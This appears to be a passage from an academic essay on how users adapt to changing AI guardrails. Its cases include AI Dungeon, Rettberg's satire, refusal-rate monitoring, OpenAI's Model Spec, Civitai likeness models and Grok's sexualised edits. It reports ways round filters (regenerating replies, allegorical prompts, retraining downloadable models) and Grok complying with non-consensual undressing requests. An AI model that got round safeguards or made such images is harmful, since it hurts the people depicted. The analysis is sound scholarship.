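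Many players threatened to leave, and some did. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. A reporter for Utah Business watched the chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, grow from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before NovelAI had a product to try. NovelAI used an open model that OpenAI did not control, and promised its users privacy. CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power, later wrote that NovelAI had reached 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers within three months.

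These are the best figures available on how many users leave after a guardrail is tightened, but they don't measure departures directly. Joining a chat server takes a minute, and a player could use both services. CoreWeave doesn't say how many came from AI Dungeon, and it had a commercial reason to make its customer's growth sound impressive. Even if all 40,000 had switched from AI Dungeon, they would be a small fraction of the million players it had attracted in its first months.

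Haddon argues that people give up a technology more easily when a functional alternative exists, but this only partly fits the case here. When Latitude switched on its filter, players had no close rival to switch to, and some signed up for one that barely existed. This suggests that suddenly tightening a guardrail can create demand for an alternative as well as send people to an existing one.

In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories, and Techdirt reports that it also agreed with OpenAI to stop blocking players whose text triggered OpenAI's filter. Under AI Dungeon's later policy, the company never moderates unpublished single-player stories. The game produces several possible replies to each input, so if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. A player may use this version for years without noticing a limit. That makes the tool more pleasant to use, but it also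 means she doesn't learn where the limits are and can't easily tell when one changes.

### Satire under changing rules

Scott Rettberg describes a more recent case of tightening in *Extending Digital Narrative with AI, Games, Chatbots, and XR* (2026). Rettberg, who leads a digital storytelling project at the University of Bergen, makes political satire with image generators. For *Republicans in Love* (2022–2023), he wrote one-line prompts for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and presented about 100 of them with the resulting pictures. He meant readers to take the prompts and pictures together, so each prompt had to be worth reading as well as instruct the model. In many of them, he asked for the style of a particular painter, such as Caravaggio.

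By 2025, when Rettberg was working on a second series, OpenAI had changed the tools in several ways. Later versions would not imitate specific artists, which he attributes to copyright. From DALL-E 3 onwards, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. It expanded one 14-word prompt comparing Republicans to rats into a 73-word description, in which the Republicans became "anthropomorphic Republican symbols". The pictures had also become more realistic. Rettberg missed the roughness and strangeness of DALL-E 2, which the artists in Taylor and colleagues' study tried and failed to get from DALL-E 3.

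In 2025 he also ran into a stricter limit on political subjects. ChatGPT's image generator usually returned photorealistic pictures, but when he asked for a satirical scene about deportations, it drew a crude cartoon. He asked for a more photorealistic version and got a refusal that cited content policy. Rettberg suspects that OpenAI was wary of angering the Trump administration, though a rule against realistic political fakes would also have produced the refusal.

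He found that he could still make pointed pictures by describing an allegory and leaving out its political target. But the joke in the first series depended on showing a blunt prompt beside the picture it produced, and it was lost when the prompt hid its target. A researcher who counted only finished images would record a successful workaround, by the usual definition, and miss the loss of the form he had invented.

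Rettberg continued the second series and also took up video generators, which in mid-2025 still gave him some of the strangeness he liked. His account covers only his own work, so it doesn't show how many other satirists changed their methods or left.

His case also shows how an update can reduce the value of what a user has learned. Ammari and colleagues list keeping a personal stock of prompts as one way students made ChatGPT part of their lives. Lina Harder, who built a chatbot of the actress Hedy Lamarr for the same Bergen project, writes that prompts are unstable across model versions. After an update, a writer may find that half of her saved prompts no longer work. When Rettberg showed the first series in 2024, the scholar Patrick Jagoda called it a kind of "rapid media archeology" because the series preserved a look that newer tools no longer produced.

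### How often guardrails move

We know about these cases because people complained, so they can't show how often guardrails change in ordinary months. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this with an automated system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks from July to September 2025, they asked several models to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Because the pages stayed the same, any difference between runs had to come from a change in the system being tested or from chance.

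| Model | Average share of pages refused | Pages sometimes refused and sometimes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 (5.55%) |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 (1.99%) |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 7 (0.22%) |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 3 (0.10%) |

Even GPT-4.1, the least consistent model, treated more than 94 percent of pages the same way every time. A user asking about randomly chosen subjects that summer would hardly have noticed any change.

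The largest difference was between two successive OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 refused less than a third as often, which fits OpenAI's announcement that it would refuse fewer requests. But GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70 percent of its refusals, while GPT-5 did so in 5 percent. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1 percent of pages, so most of the apparent loosening may have nothing to do with sensitive subjects. It's hard to be sure, because GPT-4.1 repeated many pages that were longer than the ones it called too long.

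Refusal rates on individual topics shifted suddenly, and OpenAI announced none of the changes. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon after. Texas was passing a law on abortion medication at the time, but Dai and colleagues stress that any link is speculation.

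These percentages exaggerate the change. GPT-5's jump on abortion came from two pages, and chance may also play a part. To test for chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 some pages 100 times each. It refused the history of abortion every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. They conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but chance can easily look like a new rule in a test run once a fortnight.

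The study lasted only three months and asked models to repeat encyclopedia articles, which is very different from writing fiction. It does contain a warning for crime writers, though. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4 percent of the pages, and 81.5 percent of its flags were for violence. The flagged pages included descriptions of television police dramas. The filter stayed constant between OpenAI's published updates, while the models' own refusals shifted. A novelist whose scenes are close to the limit may therefore learn to predict the filter but still be surprised by the model's refusals.

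### Defeat or repetition

One reading is that constant change defeats domestication. People build routines around things they can rely on, and a writer can't rely on a limit that may change before her next chapter. The AI Dungeon players who lost accounts over text they hadn't written had no rule to learn. Butterworth got Lily Rose back exactly as before, but he no longer trusted that he could keep it. On this reading, he had lost the confidence that lets someone stop thinking about a technology, and a switch in the settings couldn't restore that confidence.

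The other reading is that people domesticate a tool again each time it changes. Rettberg made a second series under worse rules, and Replika users worked out how to live with the filter within weeks. The theory can easily account for this, since families also coped with television programmes that changed every night. But when a broadcaster dropped a favourite programme, the whole audience lost it, whereas Replika's filter interrupted a conversation that the user thought of as her own.

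The second reading fits most of the recorded behaviour, though that record comes largely from people who stayed. The theory also accommodates it easily, since it allows for both users who adapt and users who leave. To separate the two readings, researchers would have to follow the same writers through several changes. If people learn to adapt, they should recover faster after each change. If change reduces trust, writers should commit less to the tool after each update, perhaps by keeping important chapters out of it or always having a second tool open.

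Judging by Dai and colleagues' figures, the answer may depend on what people write. The guardrails on most topics stayed the same all summer, so a romance novelist with mild tastes might use one chatbot for years and domesticate it much as a family domesticated its television. A satirist or crime writer works closer to the limits of what the chatbot allows, where a small change by the provider can remove a method she uses every day.

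Luka's cut-off date offers an unusually clean way to study the effect of restoring an earlier guardrail. People who joined Replika in the last days of January 2023 could switch back to the old version, while people who joined in the first days of February could not. Nobody could have known when signing up that the date would matter. Luka could see whether getting the old chatbot back kept people using the app by comparing the two groups a year later, counting everyone who had signed up and not only those still active in March.

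Writers can also avoid the problem by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. The guardrail then stays the same until they change it, which puts them in much the same position as the family with the Olivetti. If constant change prevents domestication, these writers should have more settled routines than those who use a provider's chatbot, even when the downloaded model writes worse prose.

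## Whether users' practice changes the guardrails themselves

A writer who runs a downloaded model can change its guardrails herself, while a writer who subscribes to a hosted service has to persuade the provider to change them or use a setting the provider supplies. All three count as alteration, but they give users very different amounts of power. They also need different evidence. Showing that users persuaded a provider requires evidence that their complaints led to the change, because the provider may have loosened the limit for other reasons.

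### OpenAI's rules for fiction

If users restart the innovation cycle, as Silverstone and Haddon hold, providers should change their guardrails in response to how people use their tools. OpenAI's record is the easiest to check because the company publishes its intended model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec and keeps older versions online. But KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

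| Date | What OpenAI published or decided |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | A first draft rules out erotica, extreme gore and other content unsuitable for a workplace |
| February 2025 | The Spec allows erotica and extreme gore in creative, scientific, historical, news and similar contexts |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces erotica for verified adults; in the Spec, "creative" becomes "artistic", and OpenAI can now vary the rule by age |
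| December 2025 | The Spec gains separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves the plan for adult content |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT gets a teenage version with tighter limits |
| October 2026 | OpenAI reorganises the Spec around five values and drops most of its rules on style |

OpenAI was considering adult material before it had any reactions to the Spec. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes a comment in the Spec's first draft that the company was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". People had been using ChatGPT for well over a year by then, so their requests may have prompted the idea, but the draft doesn't mention them.

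In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) does give users some credit, noting that "many users and developers expressed support" for a "grown-up mode" after the first draft. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), lists feedback on that draft alongside alignment research and experience with deployed models. OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It wrote that early insights from these studies "directly informed some modifications" but didn't say which ones, and conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

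This is good evidence that OpenAI listened to people's comments on proposed rules, but the innovation-cycle argument is about users' practice. On OpenAI's list, only experience with deployed models could cover months of writing with a chatbot, including the workarounds, and OpenAI doesn't say what it learned from that experience.

Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* describes users who had spent months begging OpenAI to relax its limits on sexual content. On OpenAI's own forum, a thread asking whether the new Spec meant an adult ChatGPT drew 94,443 views but only 18 replies. Most readers evidently wanted to know what the rule was and had nothing to add, as people do when somebody else makes the rules.

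Many users may have misread the February Spec. Wilkins quotes a line from it saying that OpenAI prohibited only sexual content involving minors. But OpenAI put erotica and gore in a separate class of "sensitive" content, which its models could produce only in suitable contexts. The title of a later forum thread, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, sums up the resulting frustration. The person who started the thread had asked ChatGPT about the coming rules, and it had answered that it would never allow explicit content again. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own future, but users had few better sources.

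OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October contains a change that looks like a response to such complaints. OpenAI illustrates its rule with a request for a steamy story about two people on a train. In the February version, the model could either refuse flatly or write a story without explicit detail. The October version no longer approves a flat refusal, and the model states its limit and then writes the milder story.

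Safety research explains this change at least as well. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a training method that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, instead of simply choosing whether to comply or refuse. The October Spec adopts the term "safe-completions" and softens the sample replies to requests for a terrorist group's recruitment pamphlet and for insults aimed at a gay schoolmate. The model still declines both requests but now offers something else. Novelists' frustration would not explain those two changes, so the new reply to the train story probably came from the same general revision.

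The change from "creative" to "artistic" is harder to explain, and OpenAI gives no reason for it in the rule. The new word may be narrower. A long erotic roleplay of the kind Replika's users enjoyed is plainly creative but only arguably artistic, while a crime novel is both.

### The adult mode that never came

In mid-October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" but did not say how far the erotica would go (heise online, *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

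Users had asked for this, so the announcement fits the argument that users reshape guardrails, but it also fits two other explanations. One is better safety work. Altman said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and now had better tools for dealing with that risk. The other is competition, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had added a "spicy" setting for suggestive pictures and video to its chatbot Grok in August, and OpenAI may have worried about losing customers.

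Later events separate these explanations better than the announcement does. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, and on 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes pushback from all three groups before the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had opposed the plan unanimously, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age check also mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases. About 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so if the error rate held for all of them, the check would have let about 12 million through.

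The users who wanted adult fiction in October still wanted it in March, but people with more influence over OpenAI opposed the mode. heise online adds that it would have contributed little to the business. Competition was therefore a weak reason to keep it. On the day the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expressed hope for AI that more people could "access, understand, and help shape".

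According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), OpenAI still had no launch date for the adult content option by September 2026, and ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica remained in place. OpenAI issued its reorganised Model Spec in October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the absolute prohibitions were unchanged, the order of authority was fundamentally the same, and the document as a whole was similar in practice. A big change in the rules for fiction is therefore unlikely.

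The retired style rules matter more to writers. KIberblick reports from OpenAI's list of changes that a model's style should now depend more on what its users prefer. The polish and cheerfulness that frustrated many artists are default constraints, and this revision loosens OpenAI's control over them, at least in writing. Users who kept correcting the tone may have helped cause the change. But OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that smarter models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address, which would be a reason to cut detailed rules even if nobody had complained.

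### A filter that users did change

An older case from image generation is much clearer. In November 2022 the British company Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model. The company had filtered adult pictures out of the training data, with a filter so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained that the model drew people badly. About two weeks later the company released version 2.1, trained with a less aggressive filter, and said in its release notes that it had listened to its users.

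Here the complaint arose from use, Stability AI gave it as the reason for the change, and the change followed too quickly for much else to explain it. But the company still aimed to remove adult material, and the new filter did so with fewer mistakes. Stability AI also had an unusual reason to respond quickly, because people who download a model can keep using the old version if they dislike the new one.

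Luka's partial restoration of the old Replika also followed users' protests, though it left newer customers with the filter. This case and Stable Diffusion's suggest that providers relax a limit in response to feedback when it blocks something they never meant to block or takes away something they have already sold. OpenAI's adult mode met neither condition, because the limit on erotica was deliberate and nobody had yet paid for its removal.

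Under this pattern, a crime novelist is in a better position than a writer of erotica, because a refused poisoning scene is usually a mistake by the provider's own standards. To show that writers' practice corrects such mistakes, a provider would have to publish which refusals it had reclassified as errors and how it found them. If the corrections clustered in the genres whose writers retry most often, that would be evidence that writers influence guardrails through use and not only through surveys.

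### Switches and fixed limits

Providers can also let users change a guardrail without having to persuade anyone. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec sorts its rules by who can override them, and Mowshowitz's comparison suggests the system still works in much the same way.

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec | No sexual content involving minors |
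| System | OpenAI, for instance according to a user's age | Limits on erotica and extreme gore |
| Developer | The maker of an app | A tutoring app that gives hints and withholds answers |
| User | The user, by asking outright | No gratuitous insults, unless someone wants a comic roast |
| Guideline | The user, even without asking directly | No swearing, unless someone wants a realistic pirate |

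The novelist has nearly full control of the bottom two rows. She can have a bleak narrator, a foul-mouthed porter and no moral at the end. She can't remove the limit on gore, which is in the second row, but that limit has an exception for art. When she explains that the poisoning is part of a novel, she supplies the context the rule depends on. Whether that works depends on the model's judgement of her request, so she can influence the outcome without controlling the guardrail.

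OpenAI also lets its models transform sensitive text that a user has written herself. The novelist could write the goriest version of the scene and then have the chatbot translate it or correct the grammar, but the model must not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts. It can therefore help her more with a finished scene than with a blank page, while many writers want the reverse.

App makers can adjust more guardrail settings than writers can. When OpenAI opened its image model to developers in April 2025, it let them choose between its standard filter and a less restrictive one. Google has let developers who build on its Gemini models set separate blocking thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, while keeping its protections for children fixed. A novelist who can't program gets the settings that the maker of her writing app has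 chosen.

OpenAI expects the market to protect her. The February and October 2025 versions of the Spec defend the freedom OpenAI gives developers by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". This works only if writers realize that the app is causing the restriction. If the app's hidden instructions soften her scene and she blames the underlying model, she has no reason to try a rival app that runs the same model.

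Providers now vary content limits mainly by age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) describes how the company made a stricter experience the default in August 2026 for anyone it identifies as that age, with tighter limits on violence and on explicit sexual or graphic material. Elgan takes this as an admission that OpenAI could switch off harmful features for adults too and chooses not to.

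Users can't switch off an age gate, since nobody can choose to be older. If the system mistakes an adult novelist for a sixteen-year-old, it applies the teenage limits to her murder scene. An age gate also doesn't guarantee that the limits work. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses media for children, tested the teenage version and found that the promised guardrails weren't working as described. A teenager who meets no limit because a guardrail isn't working hasn't reshaped it.

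The comedians and artists who asked for adjustable filters have therefore got part of what they wanted. Providers let users control almost everything about style but still set the terms for sexual and violent content. In some products they let developers decide whether to allow it, and in others they restrict it by age. Because people tend to keep default settings, the settings writers can change may affect less of the fiction than the written rules suggest.

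### Models that users rewrite

Users hold the most power over models they can download. They can retrain such a model to draw what it previously could not or would not, then publish the altered copy for others. Providers cannot withdraw these copies from users' machines. If reshaping means changing the guardrail itself, downloadable models are where users do it on a large scale.

Most of the research concerns Civitai, a website where people share modified image models and the pictures they make with them. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from the site. They found a disproportionate rise in sexual and other adult content, and a significant number of models that users had made to imitate real people. They also found that internet subcultures strongly influenced what people built.

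In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined the public descriptions of models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, and found almost 35,000 that reproduced an identifiable person's likeness. People had downloaded these nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Ninety-six percent of the models depicted women, ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

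Comparing the two counts suggests that roughly 15 percent of the shared models reproduce a real person, though the two studies collected their data separately. This figure doesn't measure how many models are used to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues report that many of the models signalled an intent to produce intimate images without consent, but we can't tell from the descriptions what people did after downloading. Someone may use a model with an innocent description for that purpose, or use a suggestive one for a film poster.

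Demand is also visible in the rewards, called bounties, that Civitai users offer to anyone who will make a particular model or image. *Inside the marketplace powering bespoke AI deepfakes of real women* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) reports on research into these bounties from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Most asked for animated content. A substantial minority asked for deepfakes of real people, and 90 percent of those requests targeted women.

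The download figures also show that participation is uneven. Fifteen million downloads of 35,000 models is an average of about 430 per model. A few people who know how to alter a model can therefore change what many others can make, as crackers did with games in the 1980s. Most of those others don't reshape guardrails themselves but choose a model whose guardrails someone else has removed, which is closer to exit than to alteration.

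Modifying a model to draw a particular actress doesn't always remove a guardrail, because the original model may never have learned her face. The harm usually comes from combining that new ability with a model that doesn't restrict nudity, so neither change alone explains the resulting image.

Civitai itself limits what users can share. In May 2025 it banned models and images of real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws on deepfakes, the technology news site 404 Media reported. The ban didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, but it made new ones harder to find. So although users can free a model from its developer's control, they still rely on websites to distribute it, and those websites rely on payment companies.

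### Grok and the people in the pictures

A novelist who alters a guardrail to get a darker murder scene affects her own book, but Civitai's likeness models affect the people they depict, who took no part in deciding to make the models. Early in 2026, the same problem appeared on a far larger scale in a hosted tool that its users had not altered.

In late December 2025, X, the social network that Musk owns, made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures posted there. People began replying to photographs of women and asking for versions with less clothing. Grok often posted the edited pictures, including some of children, publicly under the original post.

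| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Requests to undress people in photographs spread across X |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits image generation by Grok on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block access to Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
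| 26 January | The European Commission opens proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 images chosen at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated more cautiously that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised pictures of women.

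Part of the gap comes from each defining "sexualised" differently. The Center also didn't look at the requests behind the pictures, so its total includes both invented people and altered photographs of real ones, and the number of victims is unknown. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million showed real people who hadn't agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

Grok's loose limits mostly explain why people could make sexualised images with it. They wrote ordinary requests in plain language and didn't need enthusiasts to work out a clever wording. In February, after X had announced its restrictions, Reuters had reporters submit photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and request sexualised versions, often adding that the person did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the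 same or nearly the same requests from similar users, so the difference lay in the product.

Users still contributed by turning an editing function into a public pastime, copying one another and choosing the targets. Domestication researchers would recognise this as conversion, since users displayed the results largely so that the woman and her followers would see them. But these users worked entirely within the existing guardrail, so their response was acceptance under the definitions of the five responses.

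Most of the people who got the guardrail changed were outside that group: women who found the pictures, campaigners who counted them, and officials who could block or fine a service. The case also affected other companies' plans, or at least the mood in which they made them. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* mentions it in explaining why OpenAI might have wanted to avoid sexual content. A novelist hoping for looser limits in one tool could therefore be refused them because of how other people used a different tool.

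The European Union now sets some of these limits by law. Its ban on AI nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated material depicting the sexual abuse of children, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through an amending law that took effect in July (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but no content setting, however it is labelled, can now lawfully offer these uses in the EU, even if users want them.

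### Whose standards count

A researcher could use domestication theory to describe the Grok episode in detail without judging it wrong. The values in a "moral economy" are the household's own, and the researcher doesn't have to share them. For example, a group of men who trade altered pictures of women they know might have a routine, a shared sense of humour, rules about whose girlfriend is off limits and some prestige for the member who makes the most convincing picture. A researcher could follow the tool through appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion, and report that the group had thoroughly domesticated it.

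The woman in the picture appears in that account only as content. Domestication theory starts when people consider acquiring a technology, and she never acquired this one. Yet it has entered her household. She may have to explain the picture to her children or her employer, take down her photographs, or leave the network where she finds her clients.

This limit on what the theory can settle doesn't mean domestication researchers don't care. Understanding a practice from the inside requires some suspension of judgement, and Silverstone turned to what people owe distant others in his last book, *Media and Morality* (2007). But the theory's usual vocabulary tends to favour the user. Words such as "agency" and "making one's own" sound like praise, and they would apply equally to the men trading pictures and to the artist who got a depiction of two men kissing past a filter. To tell those cases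 apart, a researcher needs a principle from outside the theory, and the consent of the person depicted is an obvious candidate.

It would also help to study the people affected by what users do. A researcher could interview women whose pictures users had altered with Grok about what changed at home and at work, using many of the questions that domestication researchers already ask families. The interviews would show how far the users' settled routines disrupt the women's own, which studying users alone cannot show.

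Many communities apply stricter standards than the tools they use. Commenters in Shen and colleagues' study criticized each other for using celebrities' faces without consent, even though Sora had produced the videos. Some groups turn such views into written rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 public Reddit communities. Few had rules about AI, but the number that did more than doubled in about a year. These rules were more common in large communities and in those devoted to art or celebrities, and the reasons people gave for them often concerned quality and authenticity.

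Writers have done the same. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, closed it to submissions in February 2023 after a flood of machine-written stories, and reopened it with a ban on them. The people who had to read the stories set this limit, after chatbots had written them without refusing.

Rules like these restrict what members may post or submit but do not change what the tool produces. They are therefore not strictly guardrails, and a user who dislikes them can take the same picture or story elsewhere. But they are closer than any provider's setting to the moral economy that Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley described. Communities that apply their own standards to generative AI often set tighter limits than the provider does.
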